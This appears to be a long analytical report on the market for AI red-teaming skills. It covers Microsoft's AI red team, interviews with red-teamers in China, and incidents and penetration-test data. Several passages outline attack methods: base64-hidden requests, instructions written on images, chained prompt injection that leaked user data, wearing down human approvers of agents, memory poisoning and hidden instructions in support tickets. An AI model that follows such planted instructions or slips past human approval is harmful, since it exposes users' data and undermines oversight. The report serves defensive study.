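AI developers also want many people with security skills. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) analyses three years of adverts on the job board of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Of 645 posts at six AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 49% required information security skills. Only 52 posts, or 8%, required both security and research skills, the nearest match to an AI red-team job. Across the whole board, 192 posts required both. The six developers had 27% of these and universities had another 17%. These figures are only a rough guide to where such people work, because the charity lists only jobs that it thinks have a high social impact, and "research" includes policy research. They do suggest that such people are concentrated in a few places, and that even there most security jobs don't require research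 skills.

Security vendors are the other likely competitors. These figures don't include vendor pay, but there is evidence about vendors' customers. DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, surveyed 50 providers of AI security services for its *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026). Government studies had counted 66 such firms in 2025 and 111 in 2026. When asked what would help them expand their services, 70% of the AI security providers said more demand from clients, compared with 33% of ordinary software security providers. A general wish for more customers wouldn't explain why AI security firms were about twice as likely to give this answer.

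If companies were trying and failing to hire AI red teams, many should be turning to outside providers, and those providers should be short of staff rather than clients. About half the providers in DSIT's survey said that clients with little interest thought their existing security was enough or underestimated the danger. This is some of the best evidence that low demand is the problem, at least in Britain, although the respondents sell these services.

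Most businesses that get penetration tests probably don't employ anyone to do them. In the UK government study, 13% of businesses bought penetration testing from outside, the same share that had carried out a test in the later survey of security breaches. A low number of AI red-team jobs would be less worrying if companies were buying outside tests of their AI, but DSIT's results suggest that many aren't.

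### Certificates and degrees

In 2023, Mink and colleagues knew of no certification in machine learning security. Employers were still complaining about the lack of one when UK government researchers interviewed them in autumn 2024, though training providers said they were working on AI modules and qualifications. One security firm said that a module written on a Monday could be out of date by Friday. That may be true of material on particular prompts, but the mathematics of repeated attempts and the habit of asking who can write text that a model reads should stay useful for much longer.

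By the summer of 2025, 17% of ISC2's respondents had some kind of AI qualification and another 53% planned to get one. Many of these qualifications are probably about using AI. The SANS Institute now lists a course specifically on AI red teaming, SEC536, "Adversarial AI - Penetration Testing AI Systems". Judging by the title, SANS probably expects its students to come from penetration testing. According to Cisco, the US framework that defines security jobs and skills now has an area for AI security, which gives course designers official guidance.

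Certificates matter for hiring because employers often can't judge the skill themselves. Recruiters told the UK government's researchers that few candidates had long experience of AI and that some overstated their AI skills on their CVs. One employer had seen adverts that demanded three years' experience with generative AI, which hardly anyone could have had. A company that can't judge applicants' skill might reject good ones or leave a post open, and then report a shortage that a trusted exam would have reduced.

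Universities don't seem to fill the gap. Most of the practitioners in Boenisch and colleagues' 2020 survey hadn't studied the subject at university, though this evidence relies on their memories and not on a count of courses. Degrees may have improved since then, which would be fairly easy to check by reading the syllabuses.

Many UK computing graduates outside cyber security could learn to attack models, but very few of them go into security. In the 2021/22 academic year, UK universities produced 6,980 graduates in cyber security and 53,930 in other computing subjects, which would include most of those who studied machine learning. About 15 months later, roughly 30% of the security graduates in full-time work (about 1,380 people) had become security professionals, compared with about 1% of the others (about 360 people).

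### The shorter way into the job

At least for testing chatbots and agents, a penetration tester probably has less to learn about models than a machine learning engineer has to learn about security. The tester already has about half of the skills needed. Many testers are familiar with Python, the skill employers request most often in Cisco's agent-related adverts. Some employers in the UK study also thought that penetration testers already needed to understand how AI models work.

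Experience is harder to get from a course. In 2024, 63% of UK security adverts asked for between two and six years of it, and a machine learning engineer would usually start with none. One American apprenticeship described by Cisco trains people for security work in a year, with 15 weeks of teaching followed by nine months on the job, and its graduates would still be junior. ISC2 (2026) found that 62% of its respondents didn't think AI had reduced the need for basic security skills, while 26% thought it had. The respondents were security workers judging the value of their own training, so the survey is weaker evidence than the experience requirements in the adverts.

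Pay may also give testers more reason to learn AI than it gives AI engineers to move into security. A tester who adds AI skills might earn 10% or 15% more, if the premiums in job adverts are a fair guide. An engineer who could work for an AI developer might have to take a pay cut to join a bank's security department.

None of this measures how long each group takes to become competent, which probably depends on the system. Attacking a fraud model or poisoning its training data requires more statistics than misleading a chatbot, and a penetration tester could need years to learn what a machine learning engineer already knows. A bank that mainly wants to test its fraud model might do better to teach one of its own engineers to think like an attacker, and leave testing the servers to the penetration testers it already pays.

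## Reports from inside companies that do have AI red teams

Microsoft's AI red team grew out of the company's existing red teams and at first looked for ordinary security flaws and evasion attacks on older kinds of model, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). In 2021 it still worked mainly on application security. The team got access to GPT-4 before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and the team's existing methods stopped working. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded the team, writes in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team* that the testers had to start again with new tools, new procedures and a new list of the ways a system could fail.

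Some of the most experienced AI red-teamers had to relearn much of their job in 2022. A company that started a team in 2023 was therefore less far behind than its late start suggests, at least on language models, because few people at Microsoft or elsewhere had long experience of attacking them.

### A team of specialists

By 2026 Microsoft's team included a psychologist, a bioweapons specialist and a linguist, according to CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026). Siva Kumar says that some members are military veterans, some have been in prison and some never finished college. The members speak 17 languages between them.

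He doesn't give the team's size, but he says that 95% of its members speak more than one language. Taken literally, that means at least 19 people, because 19 is the smallest team size for which a share can round to 95% (18 out of 19). The paper by Bullwinkel and colleagues has 26 authors, who may not all belong to the team. A team of 20 to 40 people would fit both figures, though this is a guess.

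Microsoft seems to have dealt with the shortage of people who have all the necessary skills by putting specialists together. A language model can judge whether a reply contains hate speech, but Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found such scoring less reliable in fields such as medicine, and in several operations they relied on experts to say how dangerous an answer was. This mix of skills is probably unusual, since Majumdar and colleagues cite research in which most employees who did red teaming knew little about languages, law or ethics.

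A retailer with money for only two posts could apply the same principle as a team of 20 specialists by having a penetration tester and a machine learning engineer work together.

Even Microsoft buys outside tests. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), over the past year the company used ten firms with general expertise in AI risk and red teaming, and eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe dangers such as biological and chemical weapons. In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Siva Kumar (2026) also announced an alliance with outside researchers that includes 18 universities. The sums involved may be small. NYU (2026) reports that one of its research groups received an unrestricted gift of $25,000, about an eighth of the median salary that Orbyt lists for an AI red-teaming specialist. Because the gift is unrestricted,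 the group doesn't have to test anything in return.

Microsoft's AI red team and its conventional red team were still separate organisations in June 2026. Pete Bryan, the AI team's technical lead, told CSO Online that they increasingly work together because an AI agent combines the risks of ordinary software with those of a model. His reasoning resembles Sinha and colleagues' argument for a combined team, although Microsoft has operated for years without one.

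CSO Online also lists dedicated teams at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. OpenAI has also used outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). So a company that buys outside tests may also have its own team. But these companies all develop AI technology for others to use, and they have more to test and more people who understand it than a bank or a retailer.

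### Microsoft's first 100 products

Between 2021 and October 2024, Microsoft's team carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products, including both models and applications such as the Copilot assistants. In 2025 the team carried out more than 100 operations, 1.5 times as many as in 2024.

The red team still tests only a small part of what Microsoft releases. The company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. If an operation still covers about 1.25 products on average, 100 operations would cover about 125 products, or 5% of that number. The comparison is rough, because the two periods only partly overlap and many of the releases were probably minor features. Siva Kumar says his team tests every flagship Copilot. Microsoft reserves the team for new and high-impact technology, and product teams do their own assessments. So the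 AI red team probably doesn't test most of Microsoft's AI features before they reach customers, and a company that wanted to test everything it released this way would need a far larger team than Microsoft's.

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend that testers start with the harm an attack could cause and work backwards to how an attacker might cause it. They also advise testers to skip attacks that can't succeed. For example, an attacker can hide a forbidden request in base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. A large model may decode the request and obey it, but a small model may not understand it, so testing the small model this way wastes money. Siva Kumar says the team has found larger models easier to jailbreak in general, because they are better at following instructions.

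One operation shows how the testers combine attacks:

- They wrote prompts in a language that is rare in training data, and used them to find out which internal Python functions an application had.
- They then hid instructions in material the application would read, which made it write a script that called those functions.
- When the script ran, it sent out users' private data.

The testers wrote all of these prompts by hand. Researchers often use a more mathematical method, which calculates how each small change to an input would affect the model's output and adjusts the input accordingly. This takes a lot of computing and usually requires full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't give. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods often worked as well and sometimes better. They cite a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of 100 web pages that seemed to have got past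 a machine learning phishing detector. The criminals had used tricks such as cropping images and stretching logos, which required knowledge of phishing but little or no mathematics.

This is good news for a company that wants to train its penetration testers, because the simple methods take less time to learn. The mathematical methods may still be useful, since testers who rarely use them will miss the flaws that only those methods reveal.

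The paper describes five operations as case studies:

| System | Whom the testers imitated | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Model that reads pictures and text | A malicious user | Wrote forbidden requests on a picture, which the model often obeyed after refusing the same requests as text |
| Large language model | A scammer | Jailbroke the model and connected it to speech software, so that it could hold a persuasive conversation with a victim |
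| Chatbot | A user in distress | Held long conversations about depression, bereavement and self-harm |
| Image generator | An average user | Asked for pictures of people such as bosses and secretaries without giving a gender, 50 times for each prompt |
| Video-processing application | An attacker | Uploaded a malicious video file to exploit an outdated component |

Only the last of these was an ordinary security flaw. The application used an old version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program. An attacker could use a specially written file to make the server send requests to internal resources that outsiders couldn't reach, which is called server-side request forgery. Microsoft updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. A competent penetration tester could have found the flaw without knowing anything about AI.

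It is unknown how many of the team's findings were ordinary flaws like this one. Bullwinkel and colleagues report what share of operations looked for security flaws and what share looked for harmful content, but they don't count what the operations found. One of their five cases involved an ordinary flaw, but they chose the cases to illustrate different points, so this can't be read as a rate. Siva Kumar writes that "traditional security exploits still rule", without giving a number. The number would be useful to a CISO because, if ordinary flaws made up most of the serious findings, a company could get much of the benefit of an AI red team by having its existing testers test its AI systems.

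The last of the paper's eight lessons ends by comparing prompt injection to the buffer overflow, the kind of flaw that the Code Red worm exploited. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that prompt injection, like the buffer overflow, will never quite disappear, but that several layers of protection and better design will make it much less of a problem. In the meantime, they recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 models.

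### A year of attacks on agents

In April 2025 the team published a list of ways in which AI agents can fail. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* revises that list after 12 months of attacks on agents. The weakness the testers exploited most consistently was human approval, the requirement that an agent ask a person before it does something important. They wore reviewers down with so many requests that the reviewers approved them without much thought, took advantage of agents that only sometimes asked, and split harmful actions into steps that each seemed too minor to need a review. In several tests, an outside message led to a serious result, such as stolen data, without anyone doing anything except starting the agent.

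An analyst must confirm every downgrade made by the assistant that sorts security alerts. Microsoft recommends that software enforce such rules every time, but a tired analyst with hundreds of harmless downgrades to confirm might also confirm a harmful one. A test of the assistant therefore has to include the analyst.

Other attacks relied on an agent's memory. If the testers got one malicious instruction into it, the agent might follow that instruction again in later sessions. Many of the most damaging attacks began with the testers finding out which tools an agent had and how it worked, often just by asking it.

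Microsoft describes the frequency of these attacks as "high" or "very high" but gives no counts. Another company can use the report to decide what to test, but not to estimate how often an attack would succeed against its own agents.

### The power to stop a launch

Under Microsoft's original security development lifecycle, a central security team decided whether a product was fit to ship. The company's AI red team seems to have less authority. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that its task is only to identify risks, while product teams have the resources to deal with them. They do not mention the red team having any power to stop a launch. Tori Westerhoff, one of the team's leaders, told The AI Summit Series that the testing happens before launch and before any mitigation, and called the testing an "indicator light". Separate central reviews at Microsoft check before release that product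 teams have dealt with the risks.

Product managers may be more open with testers who can't block their launch, and Westerhoff describes the group as a small, helpful team within product development. But these testers depend on other people to act on their findings. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the video application was repaired, but not how many of the team's other findings led to repairs or how long those took. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming becomes a mere performance unless the company tracks the problems, fixes the important ones and checks that the fixes haven't caused new problems.

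Testing can delay a product even if the testers have no veto. In 2024 OpenAI announced its video generator Sora before the public could use it, and IEEE Spectrum attributed part of the delay to a red team that was to examine it for deepfakes, misinformation and bias. This shows that OpenAI allowed time for the tests, but not what it would have done about a bad result.

### Interviews with 17 red-teamers in China

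Most of what Microsoft's testers have published appeared with their employer's approval. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed people who could speak more freely because the paper identifies them only by number. The researchers recruited 17 people in China who did red teaming on generative AI or worked closely with those who did, first through LinkedIn, WeChat and similar sites, and then through participants' suggestions. After two trial interviews, they held 15 more, averaging 46 minutes. Six of the 15 interviewees worked inside technology companies, two for firms that sell outside tests, two on government projects and five at universities.

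Their employers and clients were more varied than the list of famous American teams. The participants tested systems for online shopping, fashion, social media, schools and psychotherapy, among others. The researchers also found two people who attacked AI systems in automated textile factories, but left them out because the danger was faulty cloth, not harm to users. So at least some manufacturing systems get this kind of test, though the study doesn't cover how those tests went.

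Participants with in-house roles at the technology companies reported teams of 8 to 50 people. Ren and colleagues call the teams consistently small, but a team of 50 is not small and is probably larger than Microsoft's. Team size can be misleading, though, because the participant from the team of 50 checked comments that a social media company's AI wrote under users' posts. He and three others divided up a list of banned words, which is closer to content moderation than to attacking a system.

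Some of these companies used engineers who tested AI alongside their ordinary jobs, and one team at a government research institute consisted of four part-time interns. More than half of the participants had less than a year's experience. This suggests that companies can start a team without first finding rare experts, but it doesn't show that such a team is any good. The participants also worked mostly without automated tools. Eleven had high hopes for such tools but didn't rely on the available ones, which they found inaccurate or unsuited to their needs.

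Eleven participants said that red teaming began after the developers had built the software, and four said it came just before release. These add up to 15, the number of interviews after the trial ones, though it is unclear from the paper whether anyone is counted twice. A serious finding is very unwelcome by then, because fixing a fault in the basic design means redoing work the company has already paid for and perhaps missing the launch date. A tester of an app for trying on make-up and clothes said her company had a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides.

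Penetration testing also comes late in the security development lifecycle, but earlier security work should leave fewer problems for it to find. An AI red team that arrives at the end of a project with no earlier checks has to find every problem at once, when repairs cost the most.

Two participants described pressure from managers to ease off or stop. One said that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team, the defenders, win because this would avoid a lot of trouble later. The other had tested weather prediction software. His team got in through a back door, paused the sensors that supplied the AI with data, and produced fake disaster warnings. Managers first thought the warnings might make good publicity on social media. When they understood what the attack meant, they were furious and ordered the team to stop. The flaw was in the system's architecture,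 and the defenders could not fix it.

Both people worked for firms that sold outside tests, so their stories aren't evidence about AI red teams in the strict sense. They do suggest that buying a test from another firm doesn't guarantee an honest result, since a firm that embarrasses its client may not get more work. The problem with using employees is different. One participant said that red-teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for flaws where the developers have already looked. Another participant's manager assumed the engineers would already have defended against published attacks and told the testers to avoid those and use their imagination, so nobody would find out if the assumption was wrong.

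**The regulatory minimum.** A tester at an online shopping company said it aimed to be the second least compliant in the industry, because the safest company would give its customers a worse experience and regulators would go after the least safe. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion, and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any. Even very thorough testing of this kind could fail to show whether a stranger can use prompt injection to steal customers' data.

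A team that tested an AI therapist arranged for a human counsellor to follow up when a test user showed signs of distress, because the team felt responsible for the people helping with the test.

A red team can have low standing within its organization. One participant described a government project in which six junior red-teamers faced a blue team of seventeen senior engineers. The participant said that being outnumbered put the red team under social pressure, and that the boss had warned them early on not to be too harsh. It's hard for a new graduate to tell seventeen senior colleagues that their design is wrong, and those colleagues can easily ignore the criticism.

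The work can also be unpleasant. Participants spent long periods looking at violent or pornographic output, and most of their companies offered no psychological support. At one company, managers gradually moved the checking of AI-generated pornography from men to women, who they thought were less likely to quit. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that red team members need mental health resources and ways to step back from disturbing material. If testers keep leaving because of the work, a company will have trouble building up experience, however many people it hires.

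A red team's position can improve. The participant whose boss hinted that the blue team should win persuaded his colleagues to use ChatGPT to write many convincing versions of one piece of misinformation. He said this gave the small red team so much more to attack with that it eventually began to lead the exercises.

This study is a poor basis for generalising about companies elsewhere. All the participants worked in China, where the tests partly reflect the government's demands about political content. Only two were women, and the average age was 26, so the study provides little evidence of what senior staff or executives thought. Participants who joined through friends may also have had similar experiences. The most important limit is the focus on harmful content. The researchers included only people who had dealt with harmful output and whose work concerned harm to users, so a team that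 mainly tries to steal models or poison training data would hardly appear. The study shows that these pressures exist in some places but not how common they are.

### Policies without practice

Some managers pay for a red team but hint that the defenders should win. Ren and colleagues borrow an explanation from research on organisations, which distinguishes two ways a good policy can fail. A company may adopt a policy and never carry it out, for example by promising to red-team its AI without giving anyone the job. Or it may carry out the policy in a way that doesn't achieve the purpose, like the testers who check for banned words. A survey of whether companies do AI red teaming might detect the first failure but would miss the second.

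*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes similar failures in a study of people who try to get technology companies to take the ethics of AI seriously. In Ren and colleagues' summary, these people faced three obstacles. Companies put launch dates ahead of ethics, those that relied on metrics wanted ethics quantified, and reorganisations broke up the relationships the work depended on. As a result, raising a concern was a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised groups.

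Launch dates and personal risk affect red-teamers too. The demand for numbers should be less of a problem for them than for ethicists, who may find it hard to measure fairness. A red-teamer can report that an attack worked in 30 of 100 tries and demonstrate it in a meeting. Ren and colleagues suggest that better automated tools could help testers present their findings in terms that managers care about. Reorganisations could do more damage, because a team that can't stop a launch relies on knowing which product managers will listen.

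Ren and colleagues cite earlier work in which conventional red teams also caused blame, distrust and low morale among the defenders they assessed. Companies continue to pay for those teams, so this friction alone can't explain why few have an AI red team. The pressure to launch isn't limited to China either. In *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications*, Daniels and Muneer (2026) describe immense pressure on businesses to put new features ahead of security. They are security consultants at Google Cloud, so they have an interest in saying this, but they also see many companies from the inside.

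Founding a red team gives a few people a reason to look for flaws, which is better than having nobody do it, but it doesn't remove the incentive problem. The managers who want to launch still decide when the tests happen, whether interns or senior staff run them, and what happens to the results. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) warn in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that offering red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". A weak team might even make a company less safe if executives take its existence as proof that someone has dealt with the problem.

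Microsoft seems to have handled the incentive problem better than the companies in the Chinese study. It has increased the number of operations quickly, and its pre-release reviews don't depend on the red team's influence over product managers. One of the Chinese participants thought Microsoft was able to emphasise security because it was already ahead, while companies trying to catch up saw security as a matter of avoiding mistakes and keeping up their user traffic. That is an outsider's opinion, but it is consistent with the best-known teams belonging to some of the richest companies in the industry. The difference may also be smaller than it appears, because Microsoft's testers were writing about their employer under their own names.

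Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development, when changes are still cheap and the testers seem less like a threat to the launch. Majumdar and colleagues recommend much the same. But the system will soon change after an early test, so the team has to repeat many of its attacks before release. The company would spend more on testing and less on repairs, which may not appeal to a manager whose bonus depends on this year's launch.

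## Records of attacks and of penetration tests on AI systems in use

Testing uses money and time that could go into this year's launch, and a manager who refuses to pay for it may be right if hardly anyone attacks AI systems. Records of real attacks are the most direct evidence of how often this happens, but readers need to separate attacks that fool the learned model from attacks on the software around it. If an attack would have worked even with the model behaving exactly as its owner wanted, the company needed better application security more than it needed an AI red team.

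### The sceptics' case

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that criminals who attack machine learning systems rely on simple tricks rather than the mathematical methods in research papers. They pointed out that a model is only one part of a system, and an attacker has to get past all of it. Before Facebook's classifiers analyze the content of a spam post, other layers check whether a script is posting it, whether the account is fake or stolen, and whether the account behaves like a normal user's. Blocked spammers usually can't tell which layer stopped them, so they learn little from each attempt.

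Apruzzese and colleagues also assume that attackers, like defenders, weigh the money and effort involved. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said plenty of more common attacks already got past detection and asked why anyone should prioritize this one.

Researchers looking for evidence of real attacks searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that then held more than 1,600 reports. The term "evasion" produced two results and "adversarial machine learning" six. They also examined phishing pages that Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft later cited. A commercial detector had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain in July 2022, and the researchers went through about half of them to find 100 that might have been deliberate attempts to fool it. The criminals had, for instance, blurred logos or left out the company's name.

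This sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. It would miss a perfect attack, because the detector would have classified the page as safe with high confidence and no analyst would have seen it. Apruzzese and colleagues also admit that they can't prove how an attacker made a particular page without asking that attacker.

The paper also examines a 2021 competition in which contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded. One was a single person, who finished on the twelfth day after sending 608 queries. So skilled people could fool these models quite easily, at least when the detectors gave them a score after every attempt. The paper is a good argument against spending heavily on defences against mathematical attacks, but it doesn't show that models are safe. Blurring a logo to fool an image classifier is still an evasion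 attack, and a company would want to know that it works.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) examines whether companies should build robust models, meaning models that an attacker can't reliably fool. Training one can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as training a standard model, and robust models are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

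Let *A* be the normal model's accuracy, *p* the share of its inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy that the company gives up to make the model robust. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the normal model succeeds. In the simplest version, an attack costs the company no more than an ordinary mistake. The normal model then gets (1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *p* of its inputs wrong, and the robust model gets 1 − *A* + *z* wrong. These error rates are equal when *z* = *pA*. If the normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having, even if training it costs nothing extra.

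The result depends heavily on the assumed costs. If a successful attack does ten times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, the robust model is the better choice by the same equation as long as its accuracy stays above about 86.3%. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan to a country that won't help recover it.

Their other main premise, which rests on their own judgement, is that most attacks on models are unlikely. They put the chance of poisoning near zero. They consider extraction of training data possible but manageable, because a company can use differential privacy, which adds controlled randomness to the model's answers. They rate evasion by outsiders as realistic, but argue that an attacker who knows everything about the model usually has an easier option. For example, someone who can secretly alter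 a hospital's scans to fool a diagnostic model could instead alter the diagnosis in the patient's record.

Raff and colleagues checked this view against eight cases, mostly from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. In the most expensive, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's face recognition, and took $77 million. Raff and colleagues propose fingerprints or registration in person, neither of which requires a better model. In another case, researchers got malware past the antivirus product Cylance by adding text that its model associated with trusted programs. A robust model was one of the few workable remedies in that case. The selection somewhat favours the sceptical conclusion, because it leaves out attacks that people carried out by hand, such as the one on Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which an AI red team would also want to know about.

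Even so, they advise banks, governments and firms that supply models to others to have employees or contractors list the plausible attacks on each model, which is much of what an AI red team does. They also expect that if companies improve only their ordinary security, attacking models will eventually become the easiest way in.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) found that attackers in documented evasion cases commonly started by securing a way to query the model as often as necessary, for example because a leak had exposed the model or because a copy ran on their own phone. Prompt injection against a language model can require much less preparation, since one planted web page may be enough. This makes it harder to argue that criminals will always find something easier than attacking the AI system.

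### Recorded flaws in AI software

Public databases of software vulnerabilities give some idea of how often security flaws in AI systems depend on the model. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, collected 2,888 recorded flaws in 230 open-source components used to build AI systems. Five security researchers judged whether exploiting each flaw required a language model to do something, such as write a malicious command. Only 41 flaws (1.4%) did. Another 75 were ordinary flaws in software for language models, and the remaining 2,772 were unrelated to language models.

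In 20 of the 41, a program ran code or a formula that the model had written. For example, an attacker could get an agent built with Langroid, an agent toolkit, to write a malicious formula. The program would then evaluate the formula, which might let the attacker take over the machine. Penetration testers already know not to let a program run text from an untrusted source as code, but they would have to learn to treat the model's text with the same suspicion.

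These flaws are rare, but Ma and colleagues found that 21 of the 41 had the highest severity rating. That is a much larger share than among ordinary flaws, though the paper's abstract and main text differ on how much larger.

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) studied 295 security advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026. It found no new kind of coding error, but of 100 advisories sorted by hand, 18% involved prompt injection and 20% involved a model with too much power to act. The 18% is far higher than Ma and colleagues' 1.4%, mainly because the 100 advisories came from packages probably connected to language models.

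Both studies probably undercount attacks on models, because the databases list faults in software that many organisations install. If a bank builds its own chatbot and the chatbot follows malicious instructions in a customer's email, the incident will not normally appear in any public database.

### Incidents of 2025 and 2026

On 1 May 2025 Asana, which makes project management software, released a server that connected customers' data to chatbots. It used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking language models to outside data and tools. On 4 June Asana discovered a bug that could show one customer's tasks, comments and files to another customer's users. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) puts the number of affected customers at about 1,000. According to UpGuard (2025), Asana said the exposure didn't result from a hack, and there was no sign that anyone had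 looked at another customer's data. The known consequences were nearly two weeks without the feature and the embarrassment of telling customers.

An ordinary penetration tester could very probably have found this bug by opening accounts for two invented companies and trying to read one company's data from the other's account. A little doubt remains because Asana's incident report gave no details of the coding error, as Jessica Lyons of The Register noted. Casey, who is in charge of AI security at F5, a company that sells it, presents the case in *You can’t firewall a conversation* as an example of how AI changes the threats companies face. But Casey also calls it "a classic multi-tenant bug", the kind that lets customers who share a system see one another's data. The compliance company Vanta had found a similar leak nine days before Asana did. *Vanta bug exposed customers’ data to other customers*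 (Whittaker, 2025) reports that Vanta attributed the leak to a change in its product's code.

The flaw in Lenovo's customer service chatbot, Lena, did involve the model. ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo’s customer service AI chatbot* describes how researchers at Cybernews wrote a 400-character prompt that began with a harmless question about a laptop, then told Lena how to format its answer. The answer contained malicious HTML, the code of web pages. A browser that displayed it could give an attacker the session cookies that keep a user logged in, and perhaps a way into Lenovo's support systems. The researchers told Lenovo, which fixed the flaw. The published accounts describe no theft.

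This attack is called cross-site scripting, and BetaNews' *Lenovo's Lena AI chatbot had weakness that let attackers hijack sessions* points out that it is decades old. Penetration testers look for it on most websites they test. A tester who treated Lena as another input field would have had a good chance of finding the flaw, but one who tested only the login page and the search box would have missed it. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, most of the faults the researchers listed were failures to check the chatbot's input or output. Casey instead blames Lenovo's servers for carrying out the chatbot's requests without checking its permissions, a fault that isn't on the researchers' list.

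In June 2025 researchers at the security firm Cato demonstrated an attack on Atlassian's MCP server that depended much more on the model. As Simon Willison (2025) summarises it, an outsider files a support ticket containing hidden instructions. When an employee uses an AI feature on the ticket, the model follows the instructions with the employee's permissions and copies internal data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it. The attack has no known victims. A conventional tester could have checked the server, the accounts and the permissions without finding anything wrong, because every part did what its developers intended. To find the flaw, a tester has to ask who can write the text that the model reads, as with the assistant that sorts security alerts.

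The largest loss by far was at Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange, where thieves took about $6.34 billion on 29 October 2026. The FBI blamed North Korea. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) follows the theft through Binance's own report:

- In June an engineer who wanted an AI coding tool installed a tampered program. Binance replaced his computer, but the attackers had learned his role and his colleagues' names.
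- In September they offered another engineer a fake job and got him to run malicious code on his work computer as part of the interview.
- On 20 October they used that computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two more engineers' computers. One of these held a token that allowed its owner to deploy software.
- On 29 October they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script, reached the service that approves transfers, and emptied the wallets.

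The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that Binance had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, which leaves roughly $3.5 billion.

A good penetration test or conventional red team exercise could have found several of these weaknesses. Ori Segal, who runs the security firm Cybore, listed reused credentials and overly broad deployment permissions among the steps that needed no language model, according to UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*. Segal considered the use of the company's own AI tool the new element.

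It is impossible to say whether an ordinary tester could have found the weakness in that tool. HeadTopics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* (the figure is in Australian dollars) points out that Binance didn't explain what the tool was or how the attackers used it. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* refers to "a flaw" in the tool, but the attackers may not have needed one. If the tool had permission to run commands on colleagues' computers, anyone who took over an engineer's account could have used it as intended, and a routine review of permissions would have revealed the danger. If the attackers had to trick the model, Binance needed someone who knew how to attack models, though in either case the tool evidently had access to far more than was safe.

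Counting the whole $6.34 billion as a loss from an attack on AI would also be wrong. The attackers had months to prepare and had already taken over one engineer's computer, so they might well have found another way to reach the others. But the theft fits Raff and colleagues' exception for financial institutions and targets of hostile governments.

These cases support part of the third explanation. On this record, a company whose chatbot only answers questions about its products has little reason to set up an AI red team, and would do better to have its usual testers include the chatbot. Leaving an agent untested is harder to defend when it can both read strangers' messages and access money, private data or other people's computers.

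### What paid penetration tests find

Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests, publishes figures from its own work each year. For the 2026 edition, Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), outside analysts examined more than 16,500 tests conducted over five years at nearly 3,000 organisations. These results are much better evidence than executives' opinions of their own security, since testers found the flaws themselves. But Cobalt gains customers if AI looks dangerous, its clients aren't a random sample, and severity ratings are partly subjective.

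| Measure | AI and language model systems | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Findings rated serious, 2026 | 32% | 12% in the overall data |
| Serious findings fixed, 2026 | 38% | 77% for APIs |
| Serious findings fixed, 2025 | 21% | 69% in all kinds of test |

The first row comes from Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, the second from Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* and the third from Cobalt (2025). APIs are interfaces that programs use to exchange data.

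The 32% is the share of flaws found in AI systems that were serious, not the share of AI systems that had a serious flaw. Business Wire's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, which announces the previous year's results, gives 32% as a share of tests, but Cobalt's later releases consistently give it as a share of findings. The share could also be high if testers of AI systems report fewer trivial flaws. The number of serious flaws per test would be more informative, but Cobalt's announcements don't give it.

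Prompt injection made up 37.6% of the AI findings, and Cobalt gives its severity as 34.4%. If that is the share of prompt injections rated serious, prompt injection accounts for about 40% of serious AI findings. Another 10.2% of the AI findings involved software that accepted a model's output without enough checks, as Lenovo's did. Model theft and badly designed plug-ins together made up only 0.5%.

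Prompt injection is prominent in these results, so a penetration test that leaves out the model would miss a large share of the serious flaws in such systems. But the people who found the prompt injection flaws worked for a penetration testing company, so a business can buy at least this kind of testing without having an AI red team.

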